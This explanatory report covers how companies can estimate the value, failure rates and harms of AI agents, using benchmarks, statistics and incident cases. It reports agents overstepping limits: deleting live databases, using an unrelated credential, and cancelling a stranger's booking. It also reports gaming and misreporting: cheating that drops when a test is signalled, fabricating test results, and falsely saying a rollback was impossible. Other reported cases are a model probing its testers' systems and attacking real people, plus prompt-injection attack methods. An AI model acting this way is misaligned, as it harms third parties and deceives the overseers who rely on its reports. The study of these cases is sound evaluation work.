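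Replacing that client with an AI checker would cost less, but the result may be wrong. The Center built a checker and tuned it on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model the client had asked for was malformed. Using the checker's pass rate would put the maximum running cost per success at $280 instead of $800. The checker did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a company choose between them.

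### Vendors' figures and a company's own trial

Many published figures come from firms with something to sell. *Big Tech Engineering Performance Rose 150% Per Developer Over 18 Months* is a press release from Navigara, whose business is measuring engineers' performance. The 150% figure comes from scoring changes to code, an early stage of production where Demirer and colleagues found much larger gains than in releases. It also includes the effect of everything else that changed over those 18 months. The software company Atlassian published a less flattering result in its annual survey, where the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Both percentages rely on developers' own estimates, which METR has found can be quite unreliable.

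A company can get a better figure by running its own small trial. It would list the tasks in advance, give a random half to the agent, and record everyone's time, including time spent reviewing work and fixing mistakes. METR's difficulties suggest that staff should not choose which tasks go into the trial. The company should also count finished work of acceptable quality, because an agent can easily produce more drafts, messages or code that nobody needs.

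### Benefits that savings miss

Some agents are worth having even if they save no labour. Agent B can settle a refund at two in the morning, and the customer may value that more than the company values the clerk's time. The company could estimate the value of speed from what delays cost it, for example in repeat complaints or lost customers. An agent may also make fewer errors than the people it replaces. If clerks mishandle 3% of refunds and B mishandles 1%, and each error costs $30 to correct, B's accuracy saves an average of 60 cents per refund. The company can claim this benefit only if it has measured the clerks' errors as carefully as the agent's.

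Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done, and counting the hours saved can greatly overstate the benefit of that work. One developer in METR's second trial described tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. A company that would never have paid for the 20 hours has not saved 18 hours by using AI. At $40 an hour, the work would have cost $800 by hand, so it is worth less than that to the company. If the work was worth doing with AI, its value is more than the $80 cost of two hours, ignoring the agent's running cost.

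Some of the gain from agents goes to their users' colleagues. OpenAI reported in September that fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where its engineers help with failed experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. A study that timed only the people using the agents would miss the hours those engineers saved.

### Who gains and what waiting costs

The formula gives the deployer's benefit, but the people who do the work may get little of it. Atlassian's survey found that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do, so extra work for managers offsets some of the time developers save. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 developers, estimates that AI raised their code output by 3.6%, and the gains apparently went to experienced developers.

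Some workers may lose their jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. This is a weak measure of AI's effect, because companies may have their own reasons for blaming or not blaming it. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted coding agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% among engineers. A deployer that cares about these effects should list them by group, because in a single total, a large gain for the company could hide a serious loss for a few people.

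Not deploying can also do harm. Customers keep waiting for refunds, and clerks keep making mistakes an agent might have avoided. If the company has valued the alternative honestly, the formula already includes these losses, so adding a separate "cost of inaction" would count them twice.

Waiting has some value too. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than eight months, so a company that waits six months may start with a much better agent. It would lose six months of benefit, which is small for Agent A's meeting summaries but could be large for a refund desk with a long backlog.

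## Estimating how often an agent fails

Whether Agent C is worth having also depends on how often it pays the wrong supplier or the wrong amount. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, so the company first has to decide what counts as a failure. Agent B, for example, can refuse a valid refund, pay an invalid one, or make the right decision without checking who the customer is. A test that measures only whether refund decisions are correct would miss the skipped identity check. IMDA advises deployers to test whether an agent completes the task, follows policy, and uses its tools properly.

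### Repeated runs of the same task

The simplest test gives an agent tasks with known answers and counts the successes. But an agent may get a task right once and wrong the next time, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), whose scores are now mainly of historical interest, therefore ran each task several times. The test supplies an imaginary shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, a written policy, and 15 tools for reading and changing the records. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer will accept whichever saves more money. At the end, software compares the shop's database with the only correct final state and checks that the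 agent gave the customer the right figures.

This scoring is fast and objective, but it doesn't account for how the agent reached the result. An agent still passes if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

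pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials scores 80% for one attempt, 62% for two (28/45) and 22% for five (56/252). The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the same agent scores 98% on it for two attempts. That measure suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts, such as code with automatic tests. A refund desk usually gets one attempt per customer, so a vendor that quotes pass@k makes its agent look much more dependable than customers will find it.

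GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but on only about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. The model must have succeeded at some tasks almost every time and at others hardly ever.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same kinds of request or fails occasionally on all of them. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One handles four kinds of request perfectly and always fails on a fifth, equally common kind, while the other has an 80% chance of succeeding on any request. A company using the first agent can send the fifth kind of request to its staff, but a company using the second has to check everything. The agents' pass^8 scores, which measure how often an agent succeeds on all eight attempts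 at the same task, are 80% and 17%.

The scripted customers are more predictable than real ones, and later versions of the test are meant to correct this. According to *CAST* (2026), τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, in which the customer can also operate the system, as when a support desk asks someone to change a setting on their phone.

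### What current models show

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ran each task five times on two benchmarks, τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. A company writing its own test can easily make similar errors and mistake them for agent failures.

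The twelve measures cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can identify when it is likely to be wrong) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, even though accuracy improved much more.

Consistency was low across all the models. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

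In robustness tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models performed well when tools failed at random or the format of the data changed. Surprisingly, rewording the instructions caused more trouble, though the amount varied widely between models. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same result as one who writes "cancel my subscription", so a company should test with its customers' own messages as well as its staff's tidy paraphrases.

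If an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong, staff can check only the doubtful cases. Recent models state their confidence more accurately on average, but staff also need that confidence to be higher on successes than on failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help staff choose which cases to check. Recent models have generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

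These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness, and stronger models have since been released. The method will stay useful after the scores are outdated, and a company can copy much of it by running each of its own tasks five times and testing reworded versions.

### Finishing the task within the rules

Levy and colleagues (2024) designed *ST-WebAgentBench* to catch agents that reach the right result by breaking a rule. It gives an agent tasks in business web applications together with policies, such as asking for consent before deleting a record. Its main measure, completion under policy, counts a run as a success only if the agent finishes the task and breaks none of the policies that apply. On this measure, the three agents they tested averaged less than two thirds of their ordinary completion rate. For example, an agent that completes 80% of tasks, but only 60%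 within the rules, breaks a rule in a quarter of the tasks it completes.

Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the full record of each airline conversation for violations, and found that the most recent models committed far fewer than the older ones. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is discouraging for anyone planning to use Agent B.

Tests of this kind can only find violations of rules that someone thought to write down. Some agents also cheat on tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, misconfigured a cyber security task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. An agent that succeeded in doing this would pass without the skill the test measures.

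### Simulated tools

Testing an agent on real bank accounts would be reckless, and building a realistic copy of every system it uses is slow. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools. If the agent tries to transfer money, the model generates the bank's reply, and another model evaluates whether the agent did anything dangerous. A tester can describe a new tool in a few paragraphs and try out rare situations within minutes.

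However, the invented replies may not match what a real system would return. Human reviewers judged that about 69% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen. Ruan and colleagues also chose situations because they were dangerous, so the share of runs that fail does not show how often an agent fails in ordinary work. Simulated tools are good for finding possible failures, but a company needs ordinary cases to estimate how often an agent will fail.

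### Resistance to attack

Tests of prompt injection add a hostile instruction to the material an agent reads. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became the standard test. It pairs 97 ordinary tasks, in settings such as email and banking, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. It measures how often the agent completes its task with and without an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. AgentCanary, described earlier, is a 2026 successor that covers more kinds of attack.

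An attack success rate is easy to mistake for a frequency. If Agent C misreads one honest invoice in a thousand, the company can expect that rate to continue as long as the invoices stay similar. If a certain attack works on C 1% of the time, the number of losses depends on how many people try it:

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

With no attackers, the loss is zero. But if each false invoice has a 1% chance of being paid, one attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one paid (1 − 0.99^300), assuming the attempts are independent and nobody notices the earlier ones. Attackers also choose their timing and target agents that control something worth stealing. They change methods that fail and repeat ones that work, so both the number of attempts and the success rate can rise suddenly.

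A test with fixed attacks shows roughly the least a determined attacker could achieve. It's useful for comparing two agents, or the same agent with and without a safeguard. A company whose agent controls money should assume that some attack will eventually succeed, and limit how much the attacker could take.

### How many runs it takes to show a low rate

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% will fail about 1,000 times in a million runs. To show that an agent fails less often than that, a company needs far more runs than most tests contain.

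Suppose an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

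*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1 in 20,000, the company needs about 60,000 clean runs.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million runs at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) | 50 |

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same rule at OpenAI. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a fault must occur in roughly 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Most published agent tests are much smaller. Passing all 181 hidden-instruction tasks in *AgentCanary* could only put an agent's failure rate below about 1.7%, and only for the kinds of attack tested. The rule does not cover newly invented attack methods, because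 they fall outside the population that the company sampled.

If the agent fails once in *n* runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 95,000 runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 20,000. The runs must also be independent and resemble the real work. Running the same 60 invoices a thousand times each would show very little about how often the agent fails on a new supplier's invoices, even though it would show a lot about those 60.

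Someone also has to notice the failures. If a reviewer catches only half of them, a clean record of *n* runs supports a bound of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. At the 30 cents per invoice assumed earlier, 60,000 runs of Agent C would cost $18,000, but checking each one for two minutes would take 2,000 hours and cost $80,000 at the clerk's wage. Automatically comparing the payments with past ones would be much cheaper. The company may have to repeat the runs and checks when the supplier changes the model, since the earlier runs used a different agent.

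Many companies can't afford this, and some don't handle 60,000 invoices even over several years. A company with 3,000 clean runs should use a failure rate of up to 0.1%, not zero, when it calculates the risk.

### Whether the test resembles the real work

A large sample doesn't help if the work in it is unlike what the agent will do once deployed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to solve this problem for ChatGPT by using real conversations with an older model. They removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies was their forecast for the new model, and they could compare it with the actual rate after release.

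The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was off by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, a fault in which the model uses web search as a calculator. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software environment, including its tools, closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of that environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

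They compared their method with the crude assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The method did better for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It was more useful when behaviour had changed noticeably, doing better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had shifted by at least half.

Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to test whether outsiders could make such forecasts without private data. The forecasts were surprisingly accurate for ordinary chat. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as misreporting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. So a company can't assume that a model that behaves well in conversation will behave as well when it has tools.

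### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended.

Anthropic looked for the same effect when it audited Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that a judge examined signals from inside the model and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

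In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when a single added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These figures are tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task. But a company that measured a rate of 7% in an obvious test could see a rate about five times as high in actual use.

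Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning or restriction and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was real and in the other when it was false. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models sometimes guess the purpose wrongly and respond to the wrong problem. Since the measured failure rate can be too high or too low, a company can't correct it by adding a fixed margin.

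A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cyber security evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real. Good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

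Recognizing a test probably matters most for failures that a model could avoid if it chose to, such as cheating or ignoring a restriction. It is less likely to affect whether Agent C misreads a blurred digit. Using real material also makes tests harder to recognize. In the ChatGPT simulations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

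### Which uses a company can test realistically

Agent C's ordinary work is among the easiest to test. The company already knows how its staff paid past invoices, so it can run C on them in a copy of the accounts system with no connection to the bank. Staff should review the cases where C's payment differs from the original, since the original may have been wrong. Coding agents are also easy to test, because a company can run their code in a closed environment with automatic tests. Agent A can be tested on old transcripts, but someone who attended the meeting has to judge whether each summary is right.

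Agent B is harder to test. Old complaints provide realistic first messages, but once B asks a question that the clerk never asked, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. The company then needs a simulated customer, who may be more patient or more honest than a real one. Very long jobs are also hard to test. If one run takes a week, few companies can complete even 300, so most can't show that the failure rate is below 1%.

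Old records also can't show how C would handle a fraud designed to fool it. The company can hire people to attack a test copy and find its weaknesses, but their success rate won't predict how many criminals will attack C.

Some tests become dangerous as they become more realistic. UK AISI gave its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents used that access against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. A company testing an agent that sends email or makes payments faces a smaller version of the same problem. If it cuts the agent off from real customers and banks during testing, it has to collect part of its evidence after release, while it still limits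 what the agent can do.

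## Estimating how much harm a failure does

If Agent C misreads one digit of an invoice, the company might overpay a supplier by $4 or by $40,000. Testing can show how often C misreads digits, but the size of the loss depends more on what C can do and how soon someone notices. The company can work out much of this before release from a list of C's permissions.

### What makes a failure severe

The harm a failure does depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, how many people and systems it affects, how sensitive the data is, how long the failure goes unnoticed, and whether it spreads to connected systems. Several published frameworks turn these factors into scores.

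Even Agent A, which only posts meeting summaries, can do serious harm. Posting a summary to the wrong people hardly matters if it covers sales targets and reaches six colleagues, but the same mistake matters a great deal if the summary discusses someone's illness and reaches the whole company.

Many losses grow the longer a failure continues. Suppose a fault makes Agent C send every payment to the wrong account, at 20 payments an hour averaging $500. The company loses $10,000 if someone stops C after an hour and $80,000 if nobody notices until the end of an eight-hour day. Delay also makes the money harder to recover, because a bank may be able to recall a payment only until the recipient withdraws it.

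Some damage is done before anyone can react. A coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. An agent can also destroy the evidence of a failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has permission to change files across the system. When a malicious employee asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the records an investigator would need.

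### Undoing an action and undoing its effects

A company can often reverse an action in its own systems without reversing what the action did to people.

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a customer database | Restore a backup | Business lost during the outage, and records newer than the backup |
| Paying the wrong account | Ask the bank to recall the payment | Money the recipient has already withdrawn |
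| Emailing a customer's file to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it | What the stranger has read or copied |
| Signing a contract | Negotiate a cancellation | Compensation, and other offers the company turned down |

How much harm an action does depends on more than whether it can be undone. Nobody can unsend a mistaken meeting reminder, but it wastes only a minute of a few people's time. Deleting a database can do far more harm if customers need it before it is restored.

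### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had put the project under a freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It could do so because the freeze had not removed its access to the database.

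The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. This was wrong, and he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, a temporary loss could have become permanent. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, so its messages were not a reliable way to judge the damage. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

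A similar deletion in April 2026 did more harm to outsiders. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched login details during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

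The agent needed a token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system required no confirmation. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups in the same volume. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

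The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. By then the rental firms had already turned the drivers away or served them from makeshift records, and had lost a day to emergency work.

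Railway's customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on the company's website, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway employee told another customer that such a deletion was permanent. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to software commands. He also says that Railway already offered narrower tokens, which Crane denies, but he concedes that the company didn't make the choice obvious. Whether or not narrower tokens were available, the token could do far more than its job required.

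Both agents wrote apologies listing the rules they had broken, and the founders published them. The apologies are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without a reliable record of why it acted.

Other companies have had less success recovering lost data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The deletion came weeks before release and erased months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

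### A stranger removed from a waiting list

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about an agent that removed a gym customer from a waiting list. The agent's user, an Australian named Andrew, had asked it to book popular classes. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reconstructs the incident from messages the agent sent Andrew.

The agent first found that the gym's booking system would let it reserve classes months further ahead than the rules allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already tested this by cancelling the first person's place, which moved him up to third. Andrew told it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. The booking system checked a user's identity before adding someone to a list, but not before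 removing them.

The stranger could only rejoin at the back. Gym staff might have been able to restore the place, but nobody appears to have told the stranger what happened. Andrew did have the agent report the flaw to the software provider.

Accounts differ on whether Andrew prompted the cancellation. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first, while The Next Web, citing the original news report, puts the cancellation first. The order matters less for estimating the harm than for deciding who was responsible, and Australian law on liability is also unsettled. The agent had no special access to the gym's system, so a list of the permissions Andrew had granted would not have shown what it could do. The loss was small, but it fell on someone who had not chosen to use an agent, so a deployer that counts only its own losses would miss it.

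### A hypothetical case that nobody notices

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, because a missing database is hard to overlook. A less visible failure could do more damage. For example, in a hypothetical procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker gains an agent's power over contracts and payments through a minor tool.

The imagined company reviews its procurement agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. Security specialists call an agent in this position a "confused deputy", because someone with little authority gets a more powerful system to act for them.

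Because the logs look normal, the fraud can continue until somebody questions a payment. If it cost $10,000 a week, the company would lose about $130,000 in three months. The company could try to recover the money, but its suppliers may already have acted on the altered contracts, and other agents may have used the false information.

### Why an average loss misleads

Most failures are cheap and a few are extremely expensive, so an average can describe neither. Suppose Agent C has these invented chances of losing money in a month:

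| Loss in a month | Chance |
|---|---|
| $0 | 90% |
| $1,000 | 6% |
| $10,000 | 3% |
| $200,000 | 1% |

Agent C's average loss is $2,360 a month, but it never loses that amount. Most of the average comes from the 1% chance of losing $200,000. If Agent B loses $2,360 every month in mistaken refunds, it has the same average loss as C, but only C could bankrupt a small company.

Banks and insurers use two measures that help to separate such cases. Value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below in at least 95% of months. In symbols, for a loss *L* and a level *α*,

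VaR_*α* = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ *α*

C loses nothing in 90% of months and at most $1,000 in 96%, so its 95% VaR is $1,000, compared with $2,360 for B. C looks safer by this measure because VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond the cutoff. If C's largest possible loss were $2 million instead of $200,000, its VaR would still be $1,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst part of the distribution. At the 95% level, it covers the worst 5% of months. Out of 100 typical months for C, the worst five contain one loss of $200,000, three of $10,000 and one of $1,000:

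CVaR = ($200,000 + 3 × $10,000 + $1,000) / 5 = $46,200

B's CVaR is still $2,360, so CVaR shows the difference that the average and VaR do not. If the possible loss were $2 million, C's CVaR would rise to $406,200.

The numbers to put in are hard to find. A loss with a 1% monthly chance has only about an 11% chance of appearing in a year of records, so a company that relies on its own history will usually leave out the worst case. It can estimate the size of that loss more directly, from the balance C can access and the number of payments C could send before someone checks, but its estimate of the probability will remain a rough guess.

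### Tail measures in a multi-step task

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure while an agent is working. Its system, TAS, sets one risk budget for all the steps in a task. Before allowing a step, TAS generates several possible outcomes and gives each a risk score. The score combines fixed checks, such as whether the step involves personal data or an outside destination, with a language model's judgement of how risky the step is in context.

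TAS then averages the costs of the worst outcomes, giving the most weight to the very worst. This weighted average is called a spectral risk measure. CVaR is the version that weights all outcomes beyond the cutoff equally. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, TAS blocks the step and has the agent try another. After repeated failures, it ends the task with a safe standard reply.

A shared budget can catch a series of moderate risks that would each pass a separate check. Pan and colleagues found that a budget of about 20 worked well. Two steps that use 8 each would leave 4, so TAS would block a third step that was also estimated to use 8.

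On Agent Security Bench, one of three sets of tests, TAS reduced the average success rate of attacks placed directly in the request from 77% to 45% across four models. The rate for instructions hidden in other material fell from 49% to 30%. Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. The paper's text reports relative improvements of 48% and 70%, which are larger than these averages support. On AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 6.8% of the time without TAS and 1.4% with it, and the model completed almost as many tasks.

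Pan and colleagues also replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average. The success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.2 then rose from 48% to 78%, which supports their claim that averages miss rare dangers. But the rate was only 70% with no defence, lower than with the average, so some of the rise may come from how TAS behaves with one part replaced.

These success rates measure how often attacks succeed, but not how much each one would harm a company. A success rate of 45% would also be intolerable for an agent like C. A smaller budget would block more attacks, but Pan and colleagues found that it also stops more legitimate work.

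### Failures shared by many copies

A company's losses will even out across many agents, as an insurer's claims do across many houses, only if the agents fail independently. Copies of one model often share the same weaknesses, so they may fail together.

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, and each has a 1% chance per month of a failure that costs $1,000. The average loss is $1,000 a month whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, the worst 1% of months cost about $4,400 each on average. If one flaw makes all the copies fail together, those months cost $100,000 each. With such a flaw, adding copies makes the worst case larger but no less likely.

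A shared failure could come from a model update, a badly written instruction, a malicious web page or the software around the agents. Before Railway changed its system, any customer's agent with a token that had enough permissions could delete a volume immediately. Using models from different developers would not have removed that danger.

### Failures that spread

A failure can also spread from one agent to others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical group of agents that plan work, find information and carry out tasks. A small coordination fault makes them keep revising the plan and handing work back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and gives an attacker access to sensitive data.

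How far such a failure spreads depends partly on who can stop it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. When one organisation governs all the agents, it can intervene anywhere in the system. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, no single organisation can intervene everywhere. On the open internet, the agents may have no common authority.

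An estimate that counts only the deployer's own losses can leave out harm to other companies. For example, an agent might pay a false invoice and notify a supplier's agent, which then orders materials from a third company. The deployer can stop its own agent and ask its bank for help, but it cannot cancel the supplier's order.

The framework from Reid and colleagues concerns interactions between agents, but a single agent can also harm several organisations. The effects of one command spread from Railway's system to PocketOS, then to the rental firms and their customers. A company estimating severity therefore needs to know which people and organisations depend on its systems, even if none of them use agents.

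### What incident records can show

Incident records are good evidence that a failure is possible and of what access allowed it. They are less reliable on how much harm it did, especially when written early. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, reports "significant data loss". The entry is dated three days after the deletion, and Railway later recovered the data. The same monitor lists the gym incident as *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). Counting entries would therefore give one lost place on a waiting list the same weight as a 30-hour outage.

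Calculating how often agents fail requires a count of how often people use them, as well as records of failures. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells protection for AI systems, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. If those cases came from 20,000 deployments, about 0.9% of deployments had an incident, compared with about 0.001% if they came from 20 million. For the same reason, a popular agent may appear in more records than a worse one that few people use.

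The true number of failures is also unknown. Reporters cover dramatic deletions, but a company may never discover a data leak or may choose not to disclose it. Some losses appear only in places like Railway's support forum. In a thread there titled *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a user reported that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted the database and its disk. The thread is marked as solved but has no replies, so it is unclear whether the user got the data back.

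Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers millions of interactions, but its risk scores describe what could go wrong, not the losses that followed. A company can measure both use and losses for its own agent by recording every run, every known failure, and the losses each failure eventually caused, including those to customers and other outsiders.

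## Scoring different uses on one scale

A company considering thirty agents can rarely test each one thousands of times and trace every loss it might cause. A quicker method is to score them all on one scale and review the riskiest most closely. Five recent systems offer ways to do this. They mostly separate Agent A's meeting summaries from the two agents that handle money, but have difficulty separating Agent B's refunds from Agent C's much larger supplier payments.

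### Rating impact and likelihood

IMDA gives deployers ten factors to consider for each use of an agent:

| Factors affecting impact | Factors affecting likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the work can tolerate | How much autonomy the agent has |
| Access to sensitive data | How complex the task is |
| Access to outside systems, which the agent could disrupt or leak data to | Access to outside systems, which could expose the agent to attack |
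| Whether the agent can change things or only read them, and how many kinds of action it can take | Whether another company provides or runs the agent |
| Whether anyone can easily reverse its actions | How complex the whole system is, for example whether several agents interact |

IMDA supplies no scale, weights or formula, so the result is a judgement. It illustrates each factor with a contrast, such as one between an agent that carries out financial transactions and one that summarises internal meetings. A company can therefore see that C needs more care than A, but B and C are harder to compare. B handles more personal data and talks to more strangers, while C makes larger payments, and the factors don't show which of these matters more.

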